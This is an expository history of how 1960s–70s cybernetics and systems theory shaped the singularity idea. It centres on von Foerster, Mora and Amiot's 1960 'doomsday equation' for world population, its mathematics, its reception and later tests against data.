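# Origins of the singularity concept in the cybernetics and systems theory of the 1960s and 1970s

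## Growth curves, feedback and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a supposed future point past which technology, usually greater-than-human intelligence, makes human affairs unpredictable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the phrase in the 1980s and 1990s, but much of the reasoning behind it is older. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers in cybernetics, systems theory and technological forecasting plotted the growth of population, scientific output, speed, energy and computing, and extended the curves into the future. Some asked what happens when growth itself speeds up, and their answers had little in common. In the "doomsday equation" of 1960, world population becomes infinite late in 2026. Other curves level off, or rise and then collapse.

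Which of these futures comes out of an equation depends mostly on the kind of feedback that its author writes into it.

### Cybernetics, systems theory and two kinds of feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. It grew out of a failed project of the Second World War, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led Wiener to see purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) took the field's name from the Greek word for steersman.

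A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback. It lets more fuel through when the house is colder than the setting and cuts the fuel back when the house is too warm. Wiener called such feedback negative because it "tends to oppose what the system is already doing". Positive feedback is a loop in which growth in a quantity causes further growth.

Negative feedback can also go wrong. If a ship's steering engine corrects too sharply, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further, and the mechanism swings until it breaks down. Wiener showed that if A stands for what the motor does to its input and λ for the strength of the feedback, the whole loop multiplies its input by A/(1 + λA), which is infinite when A = −1/λ. He linked that infinity to a physical oscillation that keeps growing. Control engineers could therefore already read an infinite value in a formula as a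 sign that the machine was about to leave its normal working range.

The ideas spread through ten conferences that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for between 1946 and 1953, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. At the first, in New York in March 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann described digital computers and Wiener described self-regulating machines to a group that included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Both mathematicians said their models would be useful in economics and political science, but the American Society for Cybernetics notes in *The Macy Conferences* that no economist or political scientist ever came. The Austrian physicist Heinz von Foerster joined at the sixth meeting, in 1949, became editor of the proceedings and proposed "cybernetics" as the conference title. In 1960 he was the first author of the doomsday equation. Only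 the last five meetings left written proceedings, as Umpleby (2008) points out in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, so the record of the early discussions is thin.

For its first fifteen years, cybernetics paid far more attention to feedback that cancels deviations, as in a thermostat, than to runaway growth. Maruyama (1963) complained in *The Second Cybernetics* that the field had neglected loops that amplify a deviation, though they are everywhere. Water collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water. A farmer settles at a random spot on a uniform plain, others follow, someone opens a tool shop, and eventually a city stands there. A historian would find no geographical cause for the city's location, because the first farmer settled there by chance and feedback produced the growth. Maruyama concluded that where positive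 feedback operates, similar conditions may lead to dissimilar results, even in a fully deterministic world.

Systems theory, the other new discipline, studies wholes made of interacting parts and looks for laws that hold across physics, biology and society. Its founder was the Austrian-born biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. His mathematical model of how an organism grows dates from 1934, according to the biographical note in his *General System Theory* (1968). He set out the programme for systems theory in *An Outline of General System Theory* (1950), arguing that laws of the same form turn up in different sciences because some principles apply to systems as such. ISSS's *General System Theory by Bertalanffy* quotes his description of the subject as a "general science of wholeness".

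This gave forecasters a reason to apply an equation from biology to scientific journals or aircraft. The reason was weaker than it looked, because two quantities can follow the same curve for quite different reasons, so a good fit does not show that they share a cause.

### Three growth laws

Write N for the size of the growing quantity, N₀ for its size at the start, t for time, and dN/dt for the speed at which N grows. The constant a sets the pace, and M is a ceiling. (The letter e below is an ordinary positive number that measures how strongly growth feeds on size; exp is the exponential function.)

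| Law | Equation | Percentage growth rate | Solution | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dN/dt = aN | constant, a | N = N₀ exp(at) | No ceiling, but finite at every date |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M) | falls as N nears M | N = M / [1 + (M/N₀ − 1) exp(−at)] | Settles at M |
| Hyperbolic | dN/dt = aN^(1+e), with e above 0 | rises with N, as aN^e | For e = 1: N = N₀ / (1 − aN₀t) | Infinite at t = 1/(aN₀) when e = 1 |

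Exponential growth involves positive feedback because more people have more children, but each person contributes at the same rate whether the population is large or small. The logistic law adds negative feedback, since crowding or scarcity slows growth as the population N approaches its limit M. The hyperbolic law instead adds a second positive feedback loop. If more people also means more inventors, and more inventions let each generation grow faster than the last, the percentage growth rate itself rises.

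The hyperbolic equation with e = 1 takes two lines to solve. Divide both sides of dN/dt = aN² by N². The left side is then the speed at which 1/N falls, and the right side is the constant a. So 1/N goes down in a straight line:

1/N = 1/N₀ − at

Because 1/N falls in a straight line, it must reach zero, and it does so at t = 1/(aN₀). N is infinite at that point, which is the finite-time singularity. After it, the formula gives negative values, which are meaningless for a population.

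The same line shows what happens to the doubling time. N doubles whenever 1/N falls by half, and a line descending at constant speed covers half of its remaining height in half of its remaining time. Every doubling therefore uses up half of the time that is left. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The next takes 500, the one after that 250, then 125, and so on. The total is

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000 years

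and infinitely many doublings fit into it. Ten of them, a growth of 1,024 times, are over after about 1,998 years, and all the rest fall in the last two. With a fixed doubling time of 1,000 years, by contrast, the quantity has only quadrupled by year 2,000 and needs 10,000 years for ten doublings.

The singularity does not require e to be exactly 1. Each doubling takes 1/2^e as long as the one before, so for any e above zero the times add up to a finite total. With e = 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last, and a first doubling of 1,000 years puts the infinity roughly 15,000 years away, compared with 2,000 for e = 1. When e = 0, the exponential case, the sum grows without limit. A small difference in the exponent can therefore determine whether a curve has a singularity, which is a problem because historical data rarely fix an exponent closely.

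No real population could follow the hyperbola to its end. In the example above, with one year left the next doubling takes six months, which is less than a human pregnancy. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg describes economists who, following Robert Solow, ruled out such equations because they considered infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. They also required that knowledge not begin from zero at a finite date in the past, which left only the exponential law. Sandberg thinks this is too restrictive, because a hyperbola can describe growth accurately until some factor outside the model takes over. Drawing on work by the physicist Didier Sornette and a colleague, he treats the infinity as an idealisation and a sign that a change of regime is coming.

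That defence of the equation is reasonable but limited. It gives grounds for expecting the trend to break by a certain date, but not for predicting what would follow. A famine or a fall in birth rates would fit it as well as a technological leap.

The three laws are harder to tell apart in practice than the table suggests, because over a short stretch all of them bend upward. A simple check is to replot the data, since exponential growth gives a straight line when log N is plotted against time, and hyperbolic growth with e = 1 gives one when 1/N is plotted instead. The logistic curve is the easiest to misidentify. It grows fastest at half its ceiling, M, and well before that point it is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, so early data are almost useless for estimating M.

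### What "singularity" can mean

The word now covers much more than an infinite value. Sandberg lists nine meanings in the literature, ranging from accelerating change to the midpoint of an S-curve, and remarks that the word has led some critics to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical, on the assumption that it must involve a mathematical infinity. For the history of the 1960s and 1970s, three senses need to stay apart:

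- **An infinity in an equation.** At a certain date the formula has no finite value.
- **A limit to prediction.** Past a certain point, present knowledge and experience no longer allow anyone to foresee events.
- **The arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.** Machines, or altered humans, come to outthink people as they are now. The statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, belongs here.

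Any of these can occur without the others. The doomsday equation reaches infinity but does not involve thinking machines. Prediction can have a limit without any infinity, as Maruyama's example of the farmer on the plain shows. Machines can surpass human intelligence without accelerating progress. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line and eventually passes it. The overtaking could still look sudden, because people notice differences in intelligence near the human level far more readily than differences well below it. Sandberg finds few if any writers who think literally infinite progress is plausible.

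### Henry Adams, Ulam and von Neumann

Speculation about a law of acceleration is older than any of these disciplines. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) used coal to measure progress. World output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, while each ton came to yield three or four times as much power. For the eighteenth century Adams assumed a slower doubling, every twenty-five or fifty years, and said that the exact figure hardly mattered once one admitted the acceleration. Because the doubling time shortens, growth in his scheme is faster than exponential. Adams expected Americans of the year 2000 to control unlimited power, but the chapter also allows for other outcomes, including that the mind, like a plant, would reach "its limits of growth".

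A second essay, dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, gave dates. Adams supposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, is followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, so thought reaches the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasts a century longer, the limit moves to about 2025.

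Adams's arithmetic is flawed because the result depends on the unit of time. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, and the electric phase shrinks from seventeen years to five. The phases also do not converge on a date. Repeated square roots approach one year, not zero, so the series would go on for ever if Adams had not stopped it at the ethereal phase. He did, however, present the whole scheme as a figure of speech that a physicist might one day replace with real values.

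The word "singularity" enters this history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) memorial article for a friend of twenty-five years who had died in February 1957. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He writes that humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which its affairs could not continue in their present form.

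Later writers on the singularity constantly quote this line and often read too much into it. It is Ulam's paraphrase, so it does not settle which of the two men chose the word. Ulam dates neither the conversation nor the singularity, offers no equation or mechanism, and does not mention machine intelligence. He describes technological change as accelerating and only appearing to approach a singularity, which the familiar form of human life could not outlast. The line before it in the article is about values, specifically von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things. An earlier version, preserved with the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), filed as *Ulam Obituary*, contains the same sentence and no further context. Ulam had sent that draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, and Oppenheimer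 replied that he would not change a word.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, and both men were mathematicians. A point where a function simply grows to infinity, as the hyperbola above does, is called a pole. Near an essential singularity, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam meant the phrase strictly, it describes a breakdown of prediction better than it describes runaway growth. He may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense, and we can't tell from the article which he meant.

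Von Neumann's own published views are more political. In a 1955 essay, which Fortune put online in 2013 as *Can we survive technology*, he wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit on safety, though technical progress could continue. New technology had always been able to expand into more territory and larger political units, but the Earth was running out of both. Passages reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann* bring the argument close to cybernetics. In them he treats better control as better communication of information within an organism or mechanism, and calls the total progress there "explosive". He also rejects suppressing dangerous technologies one at a time, because the parts of technology are too intertwined. The mechanism he gives for the crisis is the collision of powerful technology with small countries. He may have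 gone further in private, but Ulam's sentence is not evidence that he did.

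## The doomsday equation of 1960

Ulam's remark about a singularity included no equation. Two years later, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published an equation with a singularity, but it described human population rather than technology. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Its title gives the date on which the population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

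The physicist Heinz von Foerster had edited the Macy proceedings. His co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, worked with him in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes them as his students. Their equation is the hyperbolic law in nearly its simplest form. They added a reason to expect people to follow it and an attempt to fit it to twenty centuries of data.

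### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster came to Illinois in 1949 to run a laboratory for vacuum tubes, which transistors were about to displace. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), he was then more a technician and inventor than a scientist. He had submitted a dissertation at Breslau in 1944 and taken the examinations, but he never received the doctorate because he could not produce the required proof of "Aryan" descent. He later spent a sabbatical studying neurophysiology with Warren McCulloch at MIT and physiology with Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico. On 1 January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory as a division of the electrical engineering department.

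A few graduate students did much of the early work. Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, names Murray Babcock, Paul Weston and George Zopf in electrical engineering, Crayton Walker in psychology and Albert Mullin in mathematics and philosophy. Better-known people came as visiting professors, including the English cyberneticians Gordon Pask and W. Ross Ashby and the philosopher Gotthard Günther. Ashby, a psychiatrist who had written a standard cybernetics textbook, took a permanent chair in 1961.

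Outside sponsors paid for nearly all of the laboratory's work. According to the University of Illinois' *Heinz von Foerster*, Air Force money established the laboratory, but the first contract on the list Müller prints is from the Office of Naval Research. That contract, "Toward the Realization of Biological Computers", started on the day the laboratory opened. The first Air Force contract on the list dates from May 1959. Both services had large budgets for basic research at the time and did not insist that it lead to weapons.

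The first endnote of the doomsday article acknowledges grant C-4044 from the National Institutes of Health. This is almost certainly the grant listed as CA-04044 among the laboratory's sponsors, which ran from 1958 to 1963 and funded a study of how the body produces and replaces white blood cells. The connection to cell research explains why the article describes people as "elements" that appear by birth and cease to count at death. The article's idealized population, in which every member behaves identically, comes from a chapter von Foerster had published the year before in a book on the multiplication of cells.

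The laboratory's main theoretical interest was self-organization, the growth of order in a system that nobody arranges from outside. Researchers wanted to explain how living things organize themselves even though, under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder increases. According to Asaro, von Foerster's answer was that organisms take in energy and order from their surroundings, so order can grow locally even as it declines overall. Babcock built a machine to demonstrate the idea, using artificial neurons joined by connections that carried signals more strongly the more they had already carried. Preferred paths therefore formed from the machine's own history rather than from a plan.

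The doomsday article shows the same way of thinking, though it does not use the term "self-organization." It describes separate elements that become something like a single system by communicating.

### From crowding to coalitions

The argument begins with a population in paradise, where food is unlimited and nothing in the environment kills anyone. Let each person have γ offspring a year on average and live for t_m years, so that a fraction 1/t_m of the population dies each year. Von Foerster and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the productivity:

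a = γ − 1/t_m

If productivity is a constant, a₀, the population N grows at the speed dN/dt = a₀N, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The standard correction to exponential growth makes productivity, a, fall as the population, N, rises, because a denser population has more competition for food and is easier for predators to hunt. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, produces the logistic curve, which settles at N = a₀/a₁, where births and deaths balance. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents this correction and accepts it for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. It notes that larger numbers make it easier to find a mate, but that competition more than cancels the benefit.

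Then they changed the players. Fruit flies can't talk to one another, so each competes with all the rest in what game theorists call a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss (or nearly so). Creatures that communicate can instead form coalitions. If the coalitions keep merging, the whole population eventually acts as one player in a two-person game, and its opponent is nature. Each additional person then strengthens the coalition. More people may blunt the dangers of the environment and even raise living conditions above what nature alone would offer, so productivity should rise with numbers:

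a = a₀N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k come from the data. The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that productivity rises with population, and the only direct evidence offered for it is a sentence on the build-up of society, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. The equation uses the number of people, N, in place of any measure of communication, so an empire with roads and a scatter of isolated villages would grow at the same rate if they had the same N. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot presented the hypothesis as tentative. They also seem to have expected a milder effect than they got, since they introduced productivity as "a weak function of N".

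### From the hypothesis to the curve

Putting the new productivity into the growth equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the hyperbolic law with the exponent e equal to 1/k. The solution takes three steps.

1. Instead of N, follow the quantity N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. By the chain rule its speed of change is −(1/k)N^(−1/k − 1) × dN/dt. Substituting the growth equation cancels every power of N and leaves −a₀/k, a constant.

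2. Like 1/N in the simple hyperbola, this quantity reaches zero at some date, t₀. Then N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t).

3. Raise both sides to the power −k:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

The article calls the time left, τ = t₀ − t, "dooms-time". At τ = 0 the population is infinite and "the clever population annihilates itself".

By the same algebra, the percentage growth rate at any moment is k/τ, so it depends only on how much time is left. The population's doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, a fixed share of the time left.

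### Twenty-four estimates and three constants

To test the hypothesis, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to the late 1950s. An advantage of using world totals was that migration between regions cancels out. The estimates came from published compilations, including the *Encyclopedia Americana*, the *World Almanac*, *Harper's Book of Facts* of 1906, a League of Nations yearbook and studies by the demographers A. M. Carr-Saunders and Walter Willcox. To avoid counting the same guess twice, the authors discarded figures that appeared to be copies of one another. They also left the year 1958 out of the calculations, according to an endnote.

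They then chose the three constants by least squares, the method that makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible in total:

- t₀ = A.D. 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical (root mean square) gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent. That is a close fit over two thousand years for a curve with three adjustable constants, even allowing for how uncertain the older estimates must be.

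The value of k matters most for the theory. It was almost exactly 1, which means that doubling the population slightly more than doubles its percentage growth rate. The simple hyperbola, with k = 1, lies barely outside the stated error. If productivity had responded only weakly to population size, k would have been large.

For 1960 the time left is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99 this is 64.1, and 1.79 × 10¹¹ divided by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, puts the actual population when the article appeared at roughly 3 billion, so the formula was about 7 per cent low, an error of ordinary size for this curve. The same calculation for other years shows how the growth is distributed:

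| Year | Years left | Population by the formula | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,027 | 95 million | 0.05% | 1,020 |
| 1000 | 1,027 | 187 million | 0.10% | 517 |
| 1500 | 527 | 362 million | 0.19% | 265 |
| 1800 | 227 | 833 million | 0.44% | 114 |
| 1900 | 127 | 1.48 billion | 0.78% | 64 |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.79 billion | 1.5% | 34 |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | 13.5 |
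| 2020 | 7 | 26.6 billion | 14% | 3.5 |

The doubling times in the table differ from the printed ones because two numbers in the article are wrong. The article gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but with k = 0.990 its own formula gives 1 − 2^(−1.0101), or 0.50. It also prints a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², whereas its relation between K and a₀ gives 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The second error probably came from dividing k by K instead of by K^(1/k), as if k were exactly 1, which gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the doomsday date or the population formula, but rebuilding the curve from the printed a₀ would give populations more than a fifth too small.

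The good fit is only weak evidence for the theory of coalitions, since any other mechanism that made growth proportional to N² would have fit the data equally well. Von Foerster and colleagues nearly concede this when they remark that the equation is an adequate empirical formula even without the reasoning that led to it.

### Charlemagne's forecast

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" refers to the "interesting singularity" at t₀, about A.D. 2027, using the word in its ordinary mathematical sense. The paper cites neither Ulam nor von Neumann. Von Foerster had moved in the same Macy circle as von Neumann, but a mathematically trained author would not have needed to learn such a common term from him.

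To judge how far an extrapolation towards such a point could be trusted, they imagined earlier forecasters applying the formula to the population evidence of their own time. Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, they wrote, the error was down to about ten years because the forecast reached only 4 per cent beyond the last data point.

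The error in years falls steadily, mostly because each later forecast would have been made closer to the predicted date. As a share of the time remaining, it falls less. Charlemagne, around the year 800, would have missed by 300 years on a date some 1,230 years away, an error of 24 per cent. The figure is 26 per cent for Elizabeth in 1600, about 13 per cent for Napoleon in 1800, and about 15 per cent for von Foerster, Mora and Amiot in 1960.

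The back-tests are also not independent of the theory. Charlemagne had no figures for world population, and the authors took the numbers for his time from modern reference books. No one in 800 had a reason to choose this formula, which the authors chose in 1960, knowing about the steep growth of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They describe the back-tests as simple calculations but do not show any of them.

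They also ran the formula backwards. It gives a world population of about 200,000 a million years ago and perhaps 15,000 twelve million years ago. They jokingly called the latter the "Abominable Coal Men" of Tuscany, after a fossil ape then in the newspapers. The formula puts a solitary Adam, N = 1, at 200 billion years ago, around eight times the age they cited for the universe. They explained that the assumption of communicating elements loses its meaning that far back. This is a fair answer, but it means the law holds only between limits, and they offered no matching limit for the end of the curve.

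### The squeeze and the "peoplo-stat"

The last third of the article covers policy and a dispute between optimists, who expected technology to feed any number of people, and pessimists in the tradition of Thomas Malthus, who expected famine. The authors sided with the optimists on food. Population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that technology had always been able to support the population and would remain so for at least three more generations. The inference is weak, since any population that exists must have had enough food to survive. The authors left open whether people invented the technology they needed to feed themselves or whether the population grew because technology required more people.

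Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted the optimists' view that there would be enough food and extrapolated their population curve to the singularity. They concluded that their descendants would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." One day before the singularity, the formula gives a world population of about 62 trillion, or some two square metres of land per person.

The authors proposed stopping the growth by controlling births. They argued that people now shape their own environment more than nature does, so nobody needs to wait for famine or disease to stop it. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and cared less about the level it should hold than about how to hold it. N stays constant only when productivity is zero, which means the birth rate γ must equal the death rate 1/t_m. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the controls had to act on births. In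 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Every year of delay would make the necessary cut larger, because the gap between births and deaths kept widening.

As control engineering, this design is incomplete. Matching births to deaths stops growth at whatever level the population has reached, but it does not bring the population back after a disturbance. A population thermostat would also have to push births below deaths when N is too high and above them when N is too low. The article includes no such rule and does not specify who would measure the error or act on it. It lists measures that others had suggested, such as legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the end of tax deductions for them. It then adds emigration into space, with regret that the travellers could not receive a re-entry permit.

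Cybernetics still connects the two halves of the article. The coalition is a positive feedback loop, and the article proposes the peoplo-stat as negative feedback to counter it. Malthusian checks would also provide negative feedback, but by killing people.

### Warning, satire or lesson

Some of the press took the date literally. Science News published *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) two weeks after the original article. TIME's 1960 report was more accurate, explaining that von Foerster "does not really believe" in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real danger. The report ended by noting that he had three children. According to TIME, he favoured heavy taxes on families of that size, but the original article only lists such taxes among other people's suggestions.

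No one who has since studied the article seems to think von Foerster literally meant that the population would become infinite, but they disagree about what he did mean, and he did little to clarify it. MacEachern, a historian who studied von Foerster's papers ahead of the predicted date in November 2026, considers whether the article was a dire warning, a satire of the period's population fears, or a mathematical parlour trick. Von Foerster defended it with spirit in the letters pages of *Science* and always treated it as serious, but he never wrote about human population again.

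The case for reading the paper as satire rests mainly on its tone. The endnote on optimists who welcome more "devoted souls" cites Genesis. MacEachern found that in an early draft humanity was going to "choke" to death on the appointed day; the final wording, "squeezed", is clearer and funnier. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern sees that stagecraft in the writing. When *Science* sent him a reader's joke letter that it planned to print, even von Foerster mistook it for an attack. He wrote a withering reply, then had to rewrite it when he learned of his mistake at the last moment.

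The section on birth control reads as a real proposal with some jokes in it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also recalls the article as both playful and serious. Von Foerster had helped him early in his career, and the two discussed the article. Rocha describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of arguing that models of a stationary population were hopeless and that humanity should control its growth before the planet's limits did. His account deserves some caution because he was a grateful younger colleague recalling the discussion long afterward. But both points also appear in the 1960 text, the first in its rejection of the logistic curve and the second in the peoplo-stat.

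Rocha also attributes to von Foerster the broader lesson that extrapolation from past data must fail for complex systems because they adapt and regulate themselves. This fits von Foerster's later cybernetics better than it fits the 1960 article, in which he and his co-authors expressed "considerable confidence" in extending the past for three more generations and boasted of how short an extrapolation they needed. They thought people could decide to regulate their numbers, but did not predict that people would do so unprompted, which turned out to be the important possibility in later tests of the equation.

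The date, 13 November, is the best evidence of mischief because it was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, of Rockefeller University, who calls the choice of day a joke and points to the prediction's margin of error of five and a half years either way. Lesage (2026), in *Une étude de 1960 avait calculé la fin du monde pour aujourd'hui*, also thinks von Foerster chose the date deliberately and wanted to make an impression.

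The date may have been chosen as a joke, but the arithmetic doesn't prove it. A date of 2026.87, rounded to two decimals, could be any day from 12 to 16 November, so the title is consistent with the fit. An honest fit had only about a one in eighty chance of landing on the first author's birthday, 13 November. The margin of error runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, and in that time 13 November falls on a Friday only once, in 2026. If he wanted doomsday to fall on a birthday that was also an unlucky Friday, a very small adjustment to the data or the rounding might have been enough. The article plots the 24 estimates on a graph but doesn't list them in a table, so a reader can't easily check for such an adjustment.

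The peoplo-stat is more seriously ambiguous, since taxes and legislation on family size could mean coercion. MacEachern points out that some people who worried about population at the time wanted reproductive rights and better contraception for everyone, while others, often with racial undertones, favoured licences for childbirth or an end to foreign aid. The article endorses neither position. In a letter in the archive from November 1960, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about doomsday in *Time*, told von Foerster that women would soon solve the problem themselves if the law let them decide how many children to have. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again against her wishes. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what little influence he had for her cause. The exchange makes it harder to read him as an advocate of compulsion,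 but MacEachern doesn't claim that it reveals the purpose of the article, and a kind reply to a stranger after publication is limited evidence of what he had in mind before.

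## How the doomsday equation was tested, 1961 to 2026

The doomsday article was written to start an argument, and *Science* soon printed letters responding to it. In March 1961 the journal published letters from three medical researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory (James Robertson, Victor Bond and Eugene Cronkite), from W. E. Howland and from the mathematician Marvin Shinbrot, with a joint reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. In June it published a letter from Ansley Coale, a leading demographer who ran Princeton's Office of Population Research. Coale's letter took up two pages and the answer to it about five.

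### Engineers against demographers

Demographers objected on biological grounds that a population can't double in less time than it takes to make a baby, according to the *Science* news report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). They were right, but the formula's doubling time doesn't drop below nine months until May 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The objection therefore applies only to the last eighteen months of a 2,000-year curve and doesn't affect the forecast for 2000. The formula exceeds real limits on breeding sooner than that. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported in 1953 that the Hutterites, North American farming communities with very large families, were growing by about 4 per cent a year, a rate the formula passes in 2002.

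Splitting growth into births and deaths exposes a deeper weakness. According to the 1960 article, halving the birth rate would make it equal to the death rate, so there must have been about twice as many births as deaths. The formula's growth rate for that year was 1.5 per cent, which implies births of about 3 per cent of the population a year and deaths of about 1.5 per cent. If nobody ever died again and people kept having children at the same rate, growth would rise to 3 per cent and stop there. The formula's growth rate passes 3 per cent in late 1993, and from then on the population could follow the curve only if the birth rate rose.

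Coale was blunter. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* says the letter claimed that most demographers took the article for a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that fertility and mortality might be enough to describe a fruit fly, but that human population growth also depends on something else, which their equation was meant to illustrate. They added that a physicist could help Coale with the equations if he was still confused.

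The answer has some merit, because a demographer who extends birth and death rates into the future still needs a theory of why those rates change. But it doesn't address the difficulty that the article combines births and deaths into a single "productivity" and doesn't specify which of them a coalition changes. If coalitions mainly prevent deaths, growth can accelerate only up to a limit.

Harold Dorn, a public health statistician, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the published comments had made an extensive discussion unnecessary. He predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies* was the authors' reply, published that April.

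Demographers have long drawn the distinction in that title. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, so it is wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Demographers in official agencies generally published projections, and anyone who used them as forecasts took on the risk of being wrong. The 1960 article mixes the two. Its subtitle is conditional (population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown"), but the text also includes the claim that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

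Dorn was wrong about how quickly the formula would fail. In 1951 the United Nations projected a 1980 world population of 3.0 to 3.6 billion. The actual figure was about 4.4 billion, and the doomsday formula's 4.0 billion was closer than the top of the UN's range. The UN's projections soon improved, though. Its 1958 medium projection for 2000 was 6.3 billion, while the formula gave 6.9 billion. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion.

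### The hyperbola and interstellar travel

Astronomers were more receptive to the equation. Anyone searching for other civilizations needs some idea of whether a technical society grows, spreads or dies over thousands of years. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii treated these as astronomical questions in *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962). The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner applied the population law to them in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, published in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 1975.

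Von Hoerner used the simple hyperbola, with k equal to 1:

N = 200 billion / (2025 − t)

Von Hoerner believed that his formula had held for the whole of human existence. It gives exactly 4 billion for 1975, much closer to the real population than the 3.6 billion of the 1960 formula. But on current UN estimates, the population fell below his curve around 1980, well over a decade before it fell below the older one. Raising the curve to match the rapid growth of the 1960s had also moved the doomsday date nearly two years earlier.

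The 1960 article ended by jokingly suggesting emigration into space, which would help little even at the speed of light, the fastest speed possible. Settlers spreading out in all directions at that speed would fill a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time. After t years, the volume would be growing at a relative rate of 3/t per year, which is 2 per cent after 150 years. A population growing exponentially at 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the 1960s, would from then on grow faster than the space available to it.

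Hyperbolic growth makes things far worse, because emigrants still count towards N, so their leaving does not postpone the date when N becomes infinite. A fleet that left in 1975 at the speed of light would have been 50 light-years away by 2025. The roughly two thousand stars within that distance might have ample room for 4 billion people, but they could not hold an infinite number.

### Ahead of schedule

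The first checks against new data were encouraging for the equation. James Serrin, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, published *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* in *Science* on 11 July 1975, when world population was at or near 4 billion. Nathan Keyfitz, a Harvard demographer, still described it as "passing the 4 billion mark" in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977). The formula does not reach 4 billion until 1980, so by either account the population reached that level several years early.

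Stuart Umpleby repeated the test in September 1987 in a letter to *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The United Nations had marked the arrival of the five-billionth person two months earlier, while the equation had predicted a population of five billion for late 1989.

Umpleby was hardly neutral. He had studied at Illinois and worked in von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory before moving to George Washington University, and he became the equation's main chronicler. His *Papers on World Population* gathers the article, both batches of letters, the later checks and three newspaper cartoons by Walt Kelly that refer to doomsday. In 1990 he described the dispute as a scientific revolution in Thomas Kuhn's sense, with natural scientists, who saw instability, displacing demographers, who assumed stability. He also argued that the new theory contained the old one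 as a special case, as a good successor should. This is true in one respect, since the doomsday equation reduces to ordinary exponential growth when the exponent 1/k is set to zero.

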